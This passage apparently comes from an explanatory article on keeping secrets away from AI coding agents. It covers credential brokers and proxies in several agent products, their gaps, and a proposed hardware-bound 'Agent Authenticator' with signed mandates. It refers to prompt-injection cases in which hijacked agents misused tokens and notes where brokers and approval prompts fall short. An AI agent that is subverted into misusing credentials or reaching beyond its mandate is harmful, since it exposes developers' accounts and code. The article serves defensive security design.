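The file contains the variable's name and the permitted site, but not the key. If the agent lists its environment variables, only the placeholder appears in the context, the transcript and any code the agent writes.

Claude Code has a similar feature called masking, which relies on an experimental setting that lets its proxy decrypt traffic. If the developer doesn't list the sites that may receive a key, the proxy usually inserts it in requests to every allowed site. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent holds a limited credential, and a proxy exchanges it for the real GitHub token and restricts pushes to the current branch. Docker also uses a proxy on the host to keep Cursor's login out of Docker's sandboxes.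 Codex's cloud version instead deletes secrets before the agent starts work, so only the setup phase can use them.

A hijacked agent can still misuse the key through the broker, as the GitLost agent did with a token it never saw. But the attacker can't copy the key and use it elsewhere or after the session ends. Only a token with fewer permissions limits what the attacker can do through the broker.

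Brokers also cover fewer credentials than their descriptions may suggest. Copilot's proxy replaces placeholders only in the headers of HTTPS requests, so it doesn't help with keys in web addresses, request bodies or credential files. Some programs also reject the proxy's security certificate. GitHub warns that a command the developer lets run outside the sandbox gets the ordinary environment, which can include the real keys.

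The database password in the example setup doesn't fit this scheme either, because a Postgres connection isn't a web request. The MCP server can act as the broker instead. It holds the connection string and runs queries for the agent, so the agent never needs the password. This works only if neither the shell nor the file-reading tool can open the server's configuration file.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

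Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes replacing keys that anyone can copy with keys that can't leave the machine. The November paper identifies four failure classes behind recent credential thefts:

- The agent and other programs can read the keys, and a stolen copy works anywhere.
- The safeguards run inside the agent, so text that subverts the agent can subvert them too.
- The keys allow more than the task needs and last too long.
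- Services can't tell an agent's actions from its owner's.

The design borrows from passkeys, which let people log in without a password. A passkey is a pair of linked keys for one website. The private key stays on the person's device, often in secure hardware, and signs a fresh challenge at each login. The browser determines which site is requesting the login, so a fake site can't trick the user into signing in to the real one. An agent can't use ordinary passkeys by itself because each login needs a gesture from a person.

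In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator creates a key in the machine's secure hardware for each agent and service. A person uses their passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when that permission ends. When the agent connects to a service, the program running the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't supply a different one. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. The service then issues a short-lived token that works only with the key in the secure hardware.

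For a high-risk action, such as publishing a package, the authenticator also sends a summary to the person's phone for approval. The approval works only once, for that action. The authenticator keeps a signed record of each request it allows or refuses.

Nobody has built the full system, and the paper contains no measurements. Ganesan argues from the design that it would have blocked three of five sets of past attacks and contained the other two. Some of this benefit is available without the full system. The mandate would have contained the GitHub MCP attack by restricting the agent to named repositories, which a narrower token also does. Comment and Control would have failed because the agent's environment would have held no secrets, and a broker is also meant to achieve this.

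Hardware adds protection against copying keys, so a program that steals everything on the disk would get no key that works elsewhere. Malicious code on the same machine could still request a signature from the authenticator, and an administrator could bypass the check that rejects such requests, because it is ordinary software. A hijacked agent could also misuse anything its mandate allows.

One of the "blocked" ratings depends partly on people reading approval prompts. Ganesan counts the Shai-Hulud worm, which used stolen tokens to publish infected packages, as blocked because a person would have to approve every release and stolen credentials would not work on other machines. Tying credentials to one machine is solid protection against tokens taken elsewhere, but the approval step is weaker when the worm runs on the developer's own laptop and requests approval there. Ganesan acknowledges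 that such prompts can cause fatigue and that user studies would have to show whether people read them.
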